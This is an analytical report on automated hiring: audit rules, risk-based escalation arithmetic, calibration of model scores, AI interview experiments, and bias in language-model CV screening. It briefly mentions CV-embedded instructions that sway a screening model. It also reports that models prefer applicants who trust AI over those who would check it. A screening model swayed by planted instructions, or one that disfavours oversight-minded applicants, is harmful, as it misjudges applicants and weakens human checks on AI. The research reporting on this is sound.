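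Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers rely on data pooled from other companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that published the audit. Auditors may also use test data when they have too few real applicants. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they couldn't show how the tool treats real people.

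For tools that produce a fit score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this comparison couldn't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The auditor would report a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the women's selection rate is one-ninth of the men's. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits, but this criticism would not obviously bring it more business.

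*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole process around it. An audit of the tool alone would miss a recruiter who favours men when choosing from a balanced shortlist. The law does not require auditors to check for discrimination by age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. Enforcement may increase, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect a more aggressive approach from the city department responsible, which has gained staff and funding.

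Better rules could fix many of these faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register and checks for more groups, while Bommasani and colleagues want results for each position. Auditors could also use the employer's actual pass mark. Even then, the audit would measure only whether groups get through at similar rates. A lottery would normally do well on that test while choosing people who can't do the job. To find out whether the software is rejecting good applicants, the employer has to look at some of the applicants it rejected, for instance by interviewing a random sample.

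## The case for dividing the work by risk

Supporters of dividing the work by risk would let software handle contact that is routine and easy to undo. They would also write a rule for escalation, which means sending a case to a person when the applicant's intent is in doubt or when a mistake would be grave or hard to reverse. Auditors can discover that a filter turns away too many women, but they can't retrieve a customer database that a dishonest administrator copied on his first morning. A recruiter who read every application might not catch him either, and she would spend most of her time on people who could do little damage.

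The trade column *Set the AI influence ceiling before your tools set it for you* (Chief Talent Officer, 2026) bases the limit on AI's authority on the decision being made. AI may assist with a decision, inform it, recommend an outcome or determine it. At the last level, the output takes effect unless someone steps in. Employers can allow AI a lot of influence over routine, reversible decisions, but should usually allow less over anyone's job, pay or advancement. The limit doesn't rise because the software improves. The same HR manager might let AI draft most of a policy FAQ but give it very little influence over a dismissal.

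Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority reasons similarly about AI agents in general, which can take actions such as updating a database or making a payment. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, because continuously overseeing everything becomes impractical at scale. Thomson's *Who's accountable for automated hiring decisions?* argues that, in background checks, software should collect and verify information and people should review significant decisions. Thomson is chair-elect of the screening firms' professional association.

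Supporters disagree about where routine work ends. Thomas Ioele, who runs the staffing company TalentBridge, uses an AI recruiter for outreach, scheduling and initial screening, but told Mills (2026), in *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*, that recruiters should still judge motivation, fit and long-term potential. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane*, which describes an experiment with one vendor's product, also assigns the first interview to software. The Chief Talent Officer column is more cautious about screening, and gives the hypothetical example of a tool that removes 450 of 600 applicants before the hiring manager looks at the rest.

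An employer can end up rejecting applicants automatically without anyone deciding to. A tool starts by summarising CVs and then ranks them, someone sets a cutoff because there are too many, and eventually the cutoff triggers rejection emails. FPF (2026), a privacy non-profit, notes that Colorado's law exempts "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", but ranking and scoring can still count as influence.

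### What should trigger escalation

In their review of recruitment AI, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) propose escalating a case when the software is uncertain, mandatory evidence is missing, sources conflict, sensitive information is involved, someone wants an exception to policy, or the next step is irreversible. Each trigger is plausible but misses some cases that should be escalated. Zhao and Wei present the proposal as a design for testing, and nobody has yet shown that it improves hiring.

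Low confidence in the software's assessment is the most obvious trigger for human review. It can catch a borderline applicant, such as someone whose CV describes relevant work in unfamiliar terms, but it misses every case in which the software is confident and wrong.

Conflicting evidence, such as a reference whose dates don't match the CV, is easier to define. But checking for it also flags honest people who have changed their names or whose old employers kept poor records, and it misses careful liars, whose documents all agree. An impostor applicant, who applies under a false or borrowed identity, will try to make sure their documents agree too. Missing evidence needs different treatment. Zhao and Wei would record it as unknown and ask the applicant for it, which often takes less effort than asking a recruiter to guess.

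A request for accommodation should also reach a person. If an applicant stammers, a low score in an AI interview might reflect the stammer and not her ability to do the job, so she might ask for a written alternative. An applicant who doesn't ask may get the low score and no review. Zhao and Wei cite work by Guler and Zhu on the dilemma disabled applicants face, since software that analyses voice or gaze can penalise them or press them to reveal sensitive information. Employers could avoid some of this by offering the alternative to everyone without asking for a reason.

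Escalating every proposed rejection would address the mistakes that employers otherwise never see. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* reports that West Monroe, a consultancy, ran an AI sourcing bot alongside its own selection methods for six months and found that the bot left out candidates the firm's staff preferred. The firm would not have known about this disagreement if it had looked only at the bot's choices, though the disagreement doesn't prove the staff were right. Escalating every rejection would again create a large volume of reviews, and it would not catch a dishonest applicant who impresses the software.

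Sensitive access depends on the job, so the employer can escalate everyone who will control other people's accounts, move money or work alone with children. This doesn't help people a filter has already rejected. Unless a change in permissions triggers a new check, it also misses access gained after hiring, such as a call-centre worker's new ability to reset customers' passwords.

Some of these triggers rely on the software to detect its own limits. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, argues that a stopping point isn't a real one if the tool controls it. In the paper's example, a law firm in New Zealand uses an intake assistant to screen callers. Employees there generally have 90 days to raise a grievance with an employer. A caller who lost his job 80 days ago doesn't fit the firm's criteria, so the assistant turns him away and no lawyer hears about the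 deadline. Strydom would send any mention of dismissal or a deadline to a person, regardless of the assistant's confidence. In hiring, a job's access level can trigger human review in the same way.

### The rule behind escalation

For more than half a century, engineers have studied machines that give no answer when uncertainty is high. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Chow from 1970 as an early study. The term "reject option" is confusing in hiring because it refers to withholding an answer, not rejecting an applicant.

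Suppose every wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and holding back carries a penalty of *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers no if it is below *c*, and holds back in between. With *c* = 0.2, the machine answers only when it is more than 80% sure. If *c* is above 0.5, the machine never holds back, because guessing the likelier answer always has a lower expected penalty.

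This version treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in hiring. The earlier comparison avoids this by weighing *pA*, the expected cost of accepting an applicant who may be unsuitable, against (1 − *p*)*R*, the expected cost of refusing. Now let *k* be the cost of a review. If the reviewer always finds the truth, escalation is worthwhile when *k* is less than both, which means that

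*k*/*A* < *p* < 1 − *k*/*R*

If one review is the unit of cost, *k* = 1. If *A* = 20 and *R* = 10 for the call-centre job, the software accepts applicants when *p* is below 0.05 and refuses them when it is above 0.9, and a person reviews everyone in between. If *A* is 2,000 for the systems administrator, the lower limit falls to 0.0005, so the software can accept an applicant without review only if the chance that they are unsuitable is below one in 2,000. The upper limit stays at 0.9 because it depends only on *R*.

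So far *R* includes only the employer's loss. Counting the applicant's loss too could plausibly raise it to 100, which would move the upper limit to 0.99. At £30 an hour, a six-minute review costs £3. If one in 50 interviewees gets the job, and the job is worth £15,000 more to the applicant than her alternatives, losing the interview costs her £300 on average, or 100 times the cost of the review. If the employer owes each applicant a fair assessment, it can't offset her loss from a careless refusal against the gain to whoever gets the interview instead, even if the two are about equal, as an economist might argue.

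The same inequality explains why supporters want to automate routine contact. If either mistake is less of a burden than a review, no value of *p* makes escalation worthwhile. When a chatbot offers the wrong interview slot, everyone involved has to send one more message. Reversibility also matters because a mistake that somebody notices and undoes the next day has little time to do harm.

CV screening is harder to classify. Wrongly advancing an applicant wastes a half-hour interview, which costs as much as five reviews, so *A* = 5. An employer that counts only its own losses may put *R* below 1, and then human review is never worth its cost. With *R* = 100, a person should review everyone whose *p* is between 0.2 and 0.99, which could be nearly every applicant. Dividing the work by risk can therefore lead to nearly full automation or to a human decision about nearly every candidate, depending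 mostly on whose losses the employer counts.

### When the reviewer is fallible or busy

Research on "learning to defer", which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces to papers from 2018 and 2020, accounts for the fact that human reviewers make mistakes. A system trained this way learns where the human expert is likely to do better, rather than relying only on how uncertain the software is. In one image-recognition test, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used a penalty of 0.05 for each consultation, plus 1 if the expert was wrong, and then rescaled the total. The experts were simulations based on groups of human labellers, each group good at different kinds of image, and the system learned to send images to the more suitable experts. A hiring version might send an application with a foreign degree to a recruiter who knows that country's universities.

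Training a system to defer to people requires cases where the right answer is known, but employers don't know how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Zhao and Wei warn against treating those missing outcomes as failures. They think most of the evidence for learning to defer comes from outside recruitment.

Reviewers' mistakes narrow the range of *p* in which review is worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer in the cost example is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the applicant is suitable. A review then costs *k* + 0.1[*pA* + (1 − *p*)*R*]. For the call-centre job, the range shrinks from 0.05–0.9 to about 0.11–0.73. For the administrator, with *R* still at 10, it shrinks to about 0.001–0.04. If there is a 5% chance that he is dishonest, refusing him has an expected cost of 9.5, while asking this reviewer costs about 12 because she would let through one dishonest administrator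 in ten. For the gravest decisions, the employer therefore needs a very accurate check, not just a human one, and should withhold access until it has one.

Automation bias also reduces the value of a review. If the reviewer follows the software in half of the cases and is otherwise always right, each review costs the same but has half the benefit, and the call-centre limits move to 0.1 and 0.8. If she always follows it, escalation adds cost without changing any decisions.

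The reviewer's time is the other constraint. Suppose 200 call-centre cases a week qualify for review and she can handle 50. She should take the 50 with the highest expected cost of a mistake. If the lowest expected cost among those is 4, the limits tighten to 0.2 and 0.6, and the software decides the other 150. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that the cost of deferring therefore changes with the length of the queue, and includes the cost of keeping cases waiting in its calculations. Erin Bortz, who manages corporate recruiting at the security company Huntress, told IT Brew that a candidate who waits two weeks for a reply may already have accepted another offer.

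### Scores that aren't probabilities

This arithmetic needs a value for *p*, and most hiring software doesn't provide one. A fit score of 73 out of 100 doesn't mean that the applicant has a 27% chance of being unsuitable. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs in India, asking for a score in some trials and a shortlisting decision in others. The pass mark that best matched each model's own decisions was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. An employer that changes models but keeps its old pass mark has changed its hiring rule, perhaps without noticing.

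A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how overconfident models fail on hard cases without warning, while underconfident ones waste expensive review on easy cases. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that language models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, where escalation matters most. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence was largely independent of whether the answer was correct.

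A confidence threshold that looks sensible can fail even when the model's scores contain some information. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer et al., 2026), models marked students' answers. One model's reported confidence clustered between 0.7 and 0.9 and fell below 0.6 less than 1% of the time, yet it was wrong on a fifth to a quarter of the answers. A rule that sent every answer with confidence below 0.5 to a teacher would have sent almost none.

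*Beveridge* (2026), a benchmark by the developers of a rival kind of model, found that general language models gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. No confidence threshold can separate those answers, so a person has to check all of them or none. If 95% of the automated decisions had to be correct, users could have automated 76% of decisions with the developers' best model but none with Mistral Large 4, a general model. The developers chose the benchmark and it doesn't test hiring, but it suggests that better confidence scores are possible.

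Calibration isn't enough either. If 30% of applicants are unsuitable and the software gives every applicant a *p* of 0.3, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing whom to review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) makes this point and recommends also measuring how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

An employer can improve its scores by comparing them with later outcomes, at least for people it hired into common jobs. It can't do this for the administrator, because it would need about 6,000 similar hires without a single bad one to be 95% confident that the chance of a bad hire is below 0.0005. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off. So for sensitive access, the employer is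 better off with a fixed rule that sends every case to a person than with a threshold it can't check.

### Mistakes the software is sure about

A better-calibrated model would still make some confident mistakes. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence conflicts or the model can't capture the pattern, from novel ones, which look unlike anything in the training data. A confidence threshold is designed to catch ambiguous cases. Detecting novel ones usually takes a separate check of how much an applicant differs from past applicants. That check may flag an unusual but honest career, and it may miss a false application deliberately made to look ordinary.

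Software can also miss ordinary facts. Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from CVs and asked each model whether the CV showed evidence of them. The worst model detected the gap 26% of the time and the best 87%. Removing three required qualifications from one software engineer's CV lowered the worst model's average score from 72 to 59.5, but it shortlisted both versions every time. A rule that escalates applications with missing qualifications can't work if the software doesn't detect the gaps.

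Widening the range of cases that go to a person may not solve this. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of screening 600 constructed pairs of CVs and jobs. In one, a model judged each pair in a single step. In the other, an AI agent for the employer and another for the applicant exchanged evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, the two-agent procedure advanced 39.3% of applications, compared with 33.3% for the single step, but it also rejected some that the single step had advanced. No pass mark for the single step recovered the applications that the two agents consistently chose. Those applications weren't all just below the pass mark, so a reviewer who saw only borderline cases would probably have missed some of them. The study shows that the procedure affects who gets through, but not that the two agents chose better people.

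The employer therefore also needs to review a sample of the decisions the software was sure about. Strydom would weight the sample towards rejections, since an applicant who advances will meet someone who can still correct the mistake. Sampling can help correct a CV filter, but it is much less useful when hiring the administrator, who may already have his passwords by the time anyone draws the sample.

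### Unequal escalation

Escalating uncertain cases to a human reviewer can also create unfairness. Suppose 100 suitable applicants have conventional careers and 100 have unconventional ones, and the software would wrongly refuse 20 in each group. It flags 15 of those 20 mistakes as uncertain in the conventional group, but only five in the unconventional group. If the reviewer corrects every mistake she sees, five applicants with conventional careers are still wrongly refused, compared with 15 with unconventional careers.

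The opposite pattern can also cause harm. If the software is often unsure about people with foreign qualifications, more of them will wait for a reviewer, and some vacancies will close in the meantime. Zhao and Wei recommend comparing across groups how often the system defers and how often people override it. They don't report a measured gap in hiring, so the size of the problem is unknown. Comparing escalation rates alone wouldn't reveal it, because the two groups in the example could have equal rates if the software was also unsure about more of its correct decisions in the second group.

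Unstable scores could make access to a reviewer partly a matter of luck. Roy and colleagues found no significant average difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which its constitution protects, and other surnames. But one model scored the same IT CV, which lacked two qualifications, 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. If an employer sent CVs scoring between 60 and 80 to a human reviewer, only the second would be reviewed. The researchers chose such pairs after seeing the results, and some differences went the other way, so this is better evidence of instability than of bias against a caste.

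The ICO expects employers that rely on meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a law-firm blog, interprets this as requiring a genuine human role in each decision about each candidate. It argues that many employers with large numbers of applicants will have to accept that their decisions are solely automated and provide the required safeguards. A UK employer that escalates only doubtful cases to a person probably can't count those reviews as human involvement in rejecting the other candidates.

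## Is first contact low-risk? Evidence from automated screening and interviews

Dividing the work by risk makes sense only if employers can safely leave the early stages to software. Those stages include both collecting information from applicants, for example by interviewing them, and using it to reject some of them. The best evidence for automation concerns collecting information, and employers could easily mistake it for evidence about rejecting applicants.

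### An AI interviewer and a human judge

The largest experiment on AI interviews took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) studies about 70,000 applications for these jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible. The firm randomly assigned about 60% of the eligible applications to an AI interviewer, 20% to a human recruiter and 20% to a choice between the two. The AI interviewer introduced itself as an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test.

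In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tests automated information-gathering but not automated selection.

AI interviews raised offers by 12%, and both job starts and one-month retention by 18%, according to Zhao and Wei, who summarise the 2026 version. An earlier version by Jabarian and Henkel (2025) gives the underlying shares, with a slightly smaller gain in retention:

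| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, that is about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still employed after a month. But people hired through AI interviews don't seem to stay longer once they start. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later, so the gain in retention comes from having more starters. Among people who accepted an offer, some of whom never turned up, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's own university, mistakenly reports this as the difference among those who started. The 2026 version also found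 no fall in productivity, although Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records.

The extra offers may have several causes. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also ended about 25% of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI ended about 7% for that reason. Some of the extra offers may therefore have gone to people whose interviews a recruiter would have ended early.

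Another possible cause has little to do with AI. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, but in the AI group they judged interviews they had not taken part in. Having someone other than the interviewer judge the candidate might help even when both are human, but the experiment had no group to test this.

When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since they could talk to it at any hour. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because anyone slow to choose got a call from it, in which it explained how it worked before asking which interviewer they wanted. Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter. In a later survey, which only 14% of those invited completed, the two kinds of interview got similar ratings, except that applicants found the AI less natural and were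 less likely to report sex discrimination with it (about 3%, compared with 6% for recruiters).

Some AI interviews failed in ways that human ones couldn't. In 5% of all the AI interviews, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in 7% the software failed. At these rates, a firm that interviews 10,000 people with AI should expect about 1,200 of them to need another way to interview.

AI interviews didn't speed up hiring. Among people whom the firm interviewed remotely and eventually hired, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.58 days to 6.69, which Jabarian and Henkel attribute to recruiters taking longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. It's also uncertain whether AI interviews save money. Jabarian and Henkel estimate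 that a human interview costs $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03.

PSG supplied the data but did not take part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. He told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited, for now, to high-volume, structured jobs. The results therefore apply well to the insurer's call-centre vacancy but poorly to its search for a systems administrator.

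### When applicants must pass through the AI first

An AI interview can also turn into a rejection without anyone planning it. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments with an AI interviewer built by micro1, a recruitment platform. Two of the four authors, Ansari and Yazdani, are affiliated with micro1, which has an interest in the result. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and the software then rates the applicant's skills in a report for the recruiter.

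The first experiment tested whether the report helps recruiters choose among 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the interview. It randomly assigned applicants to recruiters who saw only the CV and a keyword score or to recruiters who also saw the AI's report. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people for an interview with a hiring manager, who didn't know which group they came from. Counting no-shows as failures, 46% of the people shortlisted with the report passed, compared with 29% of the others. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, but with so few finalists the true figure could plausibly be between about 1 and 34.

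The second experiment tested the interview in real hiring for a junior programming job with 34,493 applicants. A random 25,536 were invited to the AI interview, and the other 8,957 went straight to a recruiter. Of the 35 finalists in each group, 19 passed in the AI group and 12 in the other. The difference could easily be due to chance, although that looks less likely after adjusting for the candidates' characteristics. Neither experiment followed anyone into the job, so "better" here means better as judged by a hiring manager.

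Only a quarter of the people invited completed the interview. Recruiters could still shortlist the others, but in practice didn't consider them. About 19,000 people therefore lost their chance of the job without being rejected on a fit score or pass mark.

There is little sign that the dropouts were weaker candidates, since applicants' CVs, education, experience and sex explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Aka and colleagues suspect that many weren't looking very hard for a job. In a sample checked on LinkedIn five months later, 16% of the dropouts reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it. That fits their explanation, but it would also fit if applicants dropped out because they had no quiet room or no free 40 minutes, and had the same trouble with other employers' procedures.

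Aka and colleagues also cite a more worrying experiment by Avery and others, with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate cut the number who continued by about 53%, and deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. These results are consistent with the 78% in the Philippines, because those applicants were choosing between two fairly short kinds of interview, while micro1's applicants faced a long interview before any recruiter would look at them.

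The AI interview saved recruiters about 78 hours but took about 4,170 hours of applicants' time, or 53 hours for every hour saved. An employer that counts only its own costs will consider the interview good value.

### Can language models tell who is better qualified?

Better information helps only if whoever reads it can choose well. A CV screener is hard to test because we don't know how rejected applicants would have performed, and recruiters' own choices are a poor standard for judging its accuracy.

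In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built CVs so that they knew in advance how the candidates compared. They collected 186 job adverts and had language models write CVs that exactly met the requirements. They then made worse versions by removing required qualifications, and better ones by adding qualifications the employer preferred. In each unequal pair, one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

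Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better candidate in 96% of these pairs. Many of the other models scored below 95%, and they made more mistakes when the two CVs were more alike. Larger and newer models did better, so today's models are probably better still. But this was an easy test, and even a 4% error rate accumulates over repeated comparisons. If the best of ten applicants had to win nine comparisons like this, and the mistakes were independent, she would win all nine only 69% of the time. Real choices are usually harder, because one applicant has more experience and the other has the better qualification.

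The models could decline to choose between two equally good CVs, but they often picked one anyway. An employer with one interview slot left does have to pick somebody. But the other candidate gets a lower rank, and people who read the ranking will think she was less suitable.

Even a screener that read every CV perfectly would still rely on applicants' own claims about their skills. In micro1's second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI then found no proficiency. An outside programmer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings and was stricter on the rest. This supports interviewing more people rather than letting a CV filter decide who gets an interview, particularly for junior jobs, where Aka and colleagues found that CVs predicted success least well.

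Software that judges interview answers involves a trade-off between how many cases it decides and how often it is wrong. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested four methods on 216 invented answers. Each method could advance the applicant, not advance her, or defer. One method decided 71% of the cases and disagreed with the reference judgement in 2% of those. Another decided 93% and disagreed in 4.5%. The second method made 46 more decisions and had six more disagreements, about one for every eight extra decisions. The reference judgements were provisional and made with the help of AI, so the real error rates could be higher.

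### Cues that have nothing to do with the job

A screener can recognise the better-qualified candidate most of the time and still respond to things that shouldn't matter. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested one such irrelevant cue, an applicant's attitude to AI. They took 566 real CVs that didn't mention AI and had a language model rewrite the personal statement in different ways, leaving the qualifications alone. One version expressed strong trust in AI, another stressed checking AI's output and keeping people in charge, and a third didn't mention AI.

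All seven models they tested preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one. GPT-4o chose the trusting version about nine times in ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often, but it also strongly preferred the CV that didn't mention AI to the one that urged caution. An employer looking for someone to supervise its hiring software could therefore screen out the applicants who say they would check it. Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limited the effect, so it probably matters most between similar candidates, and a vacancy with hundreds of applicants will have many of those near the pass mark.

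Writing style can also affect screening. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference doesn't depend on the candidate's quality, so it would reward applicants for their choice of chatbot. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that screeners react to changes in how a CV presents the same competence. Applicants can exploit this sort of weakness. Zhao and Wei cite research in which instructions embedded in a CV influenced the model's assessment.

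The evidence on race is more mixed than the usual warnings suggest. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 paired job postings each, using a method modelled on correspondence experiments with human employers. Models released in 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or one in the opposite direction from that in older models. Castleman and colleagues also found that some models favoured Black and female candidates for certain jobs, including software engineering. Another audit, listed by Zhao and Wei, found only small effects in 30,384 controlled evaluations.

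So an employer can't assume that a language model will or won't discriminate against a particular group. It also can't rely on last year's audit if the vendor has since replaced the underlying model, because that audit covered a different model and the new one may be biased in the opposite direction.

Removing names from CVs is a common precaution, but it may not hide a candidate's ethnicity from a language model. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 constructed CVs and found that the models could still infer ethnicity from cultural clues in the text. When the clues were prominent, the models inferred it correctly every time.

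### Accents and disabilities

An AI interviewer has to turn speech into text before it can respond, and a transcription mistake can change what the applicant seems to have said. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these rates don't describe current products. But the average error rate can fall while a gap between groups remains, and an employer needs to know the error rate for its own applicants, including those who stammer or speak with a strong accent.

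The Philippine experiment can't provide that figure. The jobs required fluent English, and Jabarian and Henkel describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one. The 7% technical failure rate includes interviews in which the system broke down, but not those in which it misheard an answer and carried on.

The harm from a transcription error depends partly on whether recruiters check the original answer. PSG's recruiters had the recording as well as the transcript, so they could check an answer that made no sense. Recruiters using micro1's software also get a link to the video and transcript, but Aka and colleagues note that they typically don't open it. If recruiters see only a skill rating, they can't tell whether a low rating reflects a bad answer or a transcription error.

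In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado and federal civil rights agencies against Intuit, which makes tax software, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. They acted for a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning for her HireVue interview, but Intuit refused, later turned her down and advised her to practise active listening. Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit hadn't used its AI assessment. If so, the case is weaker evidence about automated scoring. The alleged refusal would still matter, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether a person or software scores the answers.

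Applicants can usually anticipate problems caused by their accent or disability, unlike those caused by most of the other irrelevant cues. A Deaf applicant usually knows beforehand that a spoken interview will cause trouble, whereas an applicant who criticizes AI will never know that she lost the job because of it. A written alternative therefore helps most if the employer offers it before the interview. Reviewing the applicant's score afterwards is a poor substitute because the reviewer would have only the flawed interview to assess.

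### When many employers use the same screener

An applicant misses out on one job when a recruiter misreads her CV, but if many employers use the same screening software, she can be rejected by all of them because of a single misreading.

If ten employers each reject half of their applicants and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.5 to the power of ten, or about one in 1,000. If they share one model and one pass mark, the chance is one in two, and applying to more of them doesn't help.

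Real hiring falls between these extremes. In the pymetrics data described earlier, 42 of the company's models screened applicants for more than one employer, so failing with one employer meant failing with every other employer that used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if employers decided independently. They also checked Kline, Rose and Walters's correspondence experiment for the same pattern and found that assuming independent decisions predicted its results very accurately. Shared software therefore seems to have introduced the problem of repeated rejection of the same person.

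*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether more people end up out of work when employers rank applicants the same way. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without however the employers rank them. Someone rejected for one job can also still get another. The person ranked 50th may lose the first vacancy to a stronger candidate, but that candidate then leaves the pool and everyone below moves up.

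This reply works well where employers have vacancies to fill and take the best person still available. It works less well where they use a fixed pass mark, because an applicant below the mark stays below it however many others find jobs. Even where the total is the same, shared software affects who the unlucky ten are. If it ranks people accurately, they will be the ten least suitable. If it underrates people with unconventional careers, it will rank the same people too low every time, whereas at least one of ten different screeners might have rated them fairly.

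None of the ten employers can see this, since each sees only its own rejections. The vendor could see it, and so could a court or regulator with access to the vendor's data. In June 2026, a federal judge in California allowed a class action over Workday's screening software to proceed, and this is one reason the case matters beyond its plaintiffs.

### Which early mistakes can be undone

How easy an early mistake is to undo depends on whether the applicant is still being considered afterwards and whether somebody can notice the problem while the job is open.

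Scheduling, reminders and routine questions are mostly low-risk, because an applicant who gets the wrong interview time, for example, can write back to correct it. The exception is a wrong answer that makes someone give up, such as a chatbot saying that a job requires a degree when it doesn't. The employer's records then show only that the person asked a question and never applied. Employers should therefore restrict a chatbot's answers about eligibility to the published requirements and have it pass anything else to a recruiter.

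An AI interview can collect information for a recruiter or, in effect, reject applicants. At PSG, it mostly collected information, because a recruiter reviewed it before deciding, but the calls that the AI cut short over a failed requirement were closer to rejections. At micro1, three-quarters of the people invited didn't finish the same kind of interview, and recruiters ignored them, so in effect it rejected them. An employer can find out which its own interview does by counting the people whose applications nobody opened after a dropped call, an unfinished interview or a request for another format.

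The purpose of screening is to remove applicants. A fit score with a cutoff rejects everyone below the cutoff, and a ranked list in effect rejects everyone the recruiter doesn't reach. Knock-out rules also reject people, but their mistakes are easier to correct. If an employer tells an applicant that it rejected her for lacking a licence she does have, she can send a copy, but she can't do much if it tells her only that she scored 61.

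Under the divided approach, software would handle most of the early stages of the insurer's call-centre vacancy, but nearly all the refusals happen in those stages. The employer could keep these refusals reversible until the vacancy closes by holding rejected applications and having a person review any that applicants challenge. Applicants would probably welcome this. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which people thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed its AI's rejection, though neither study established that the manager's decisions were more accurate.

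## Do human reviewers correct automated recommendations?

A manager who reviews automated rejections improves on them only if she overturns the wrong ones and leaves the right ones alone. All three views of hiring depend on a reviewer doing this. If a person must decide about every candidate, she will usually see the software's recommendation. Under system-level oversight she hears appeals, and under the divided approach she reviews the doubtful cases.

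A reviewer may accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias, or reject a good one because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. You can't tell which of these errors, if any, she is making from how often she agrees with the software. Suppose the software is right about 85 of 100 applicants, and two reviewers each agree with it 85 times. One overrides its 15 mistakes and gets all 100 applicants right, while the other accepts the 15 mistakes, overrides 15 good recommendations and gets 70 right.

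### How closely people follow biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory software (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The 1,411 participants worked in HR or banking in Italy and Germany. The HR professionals chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

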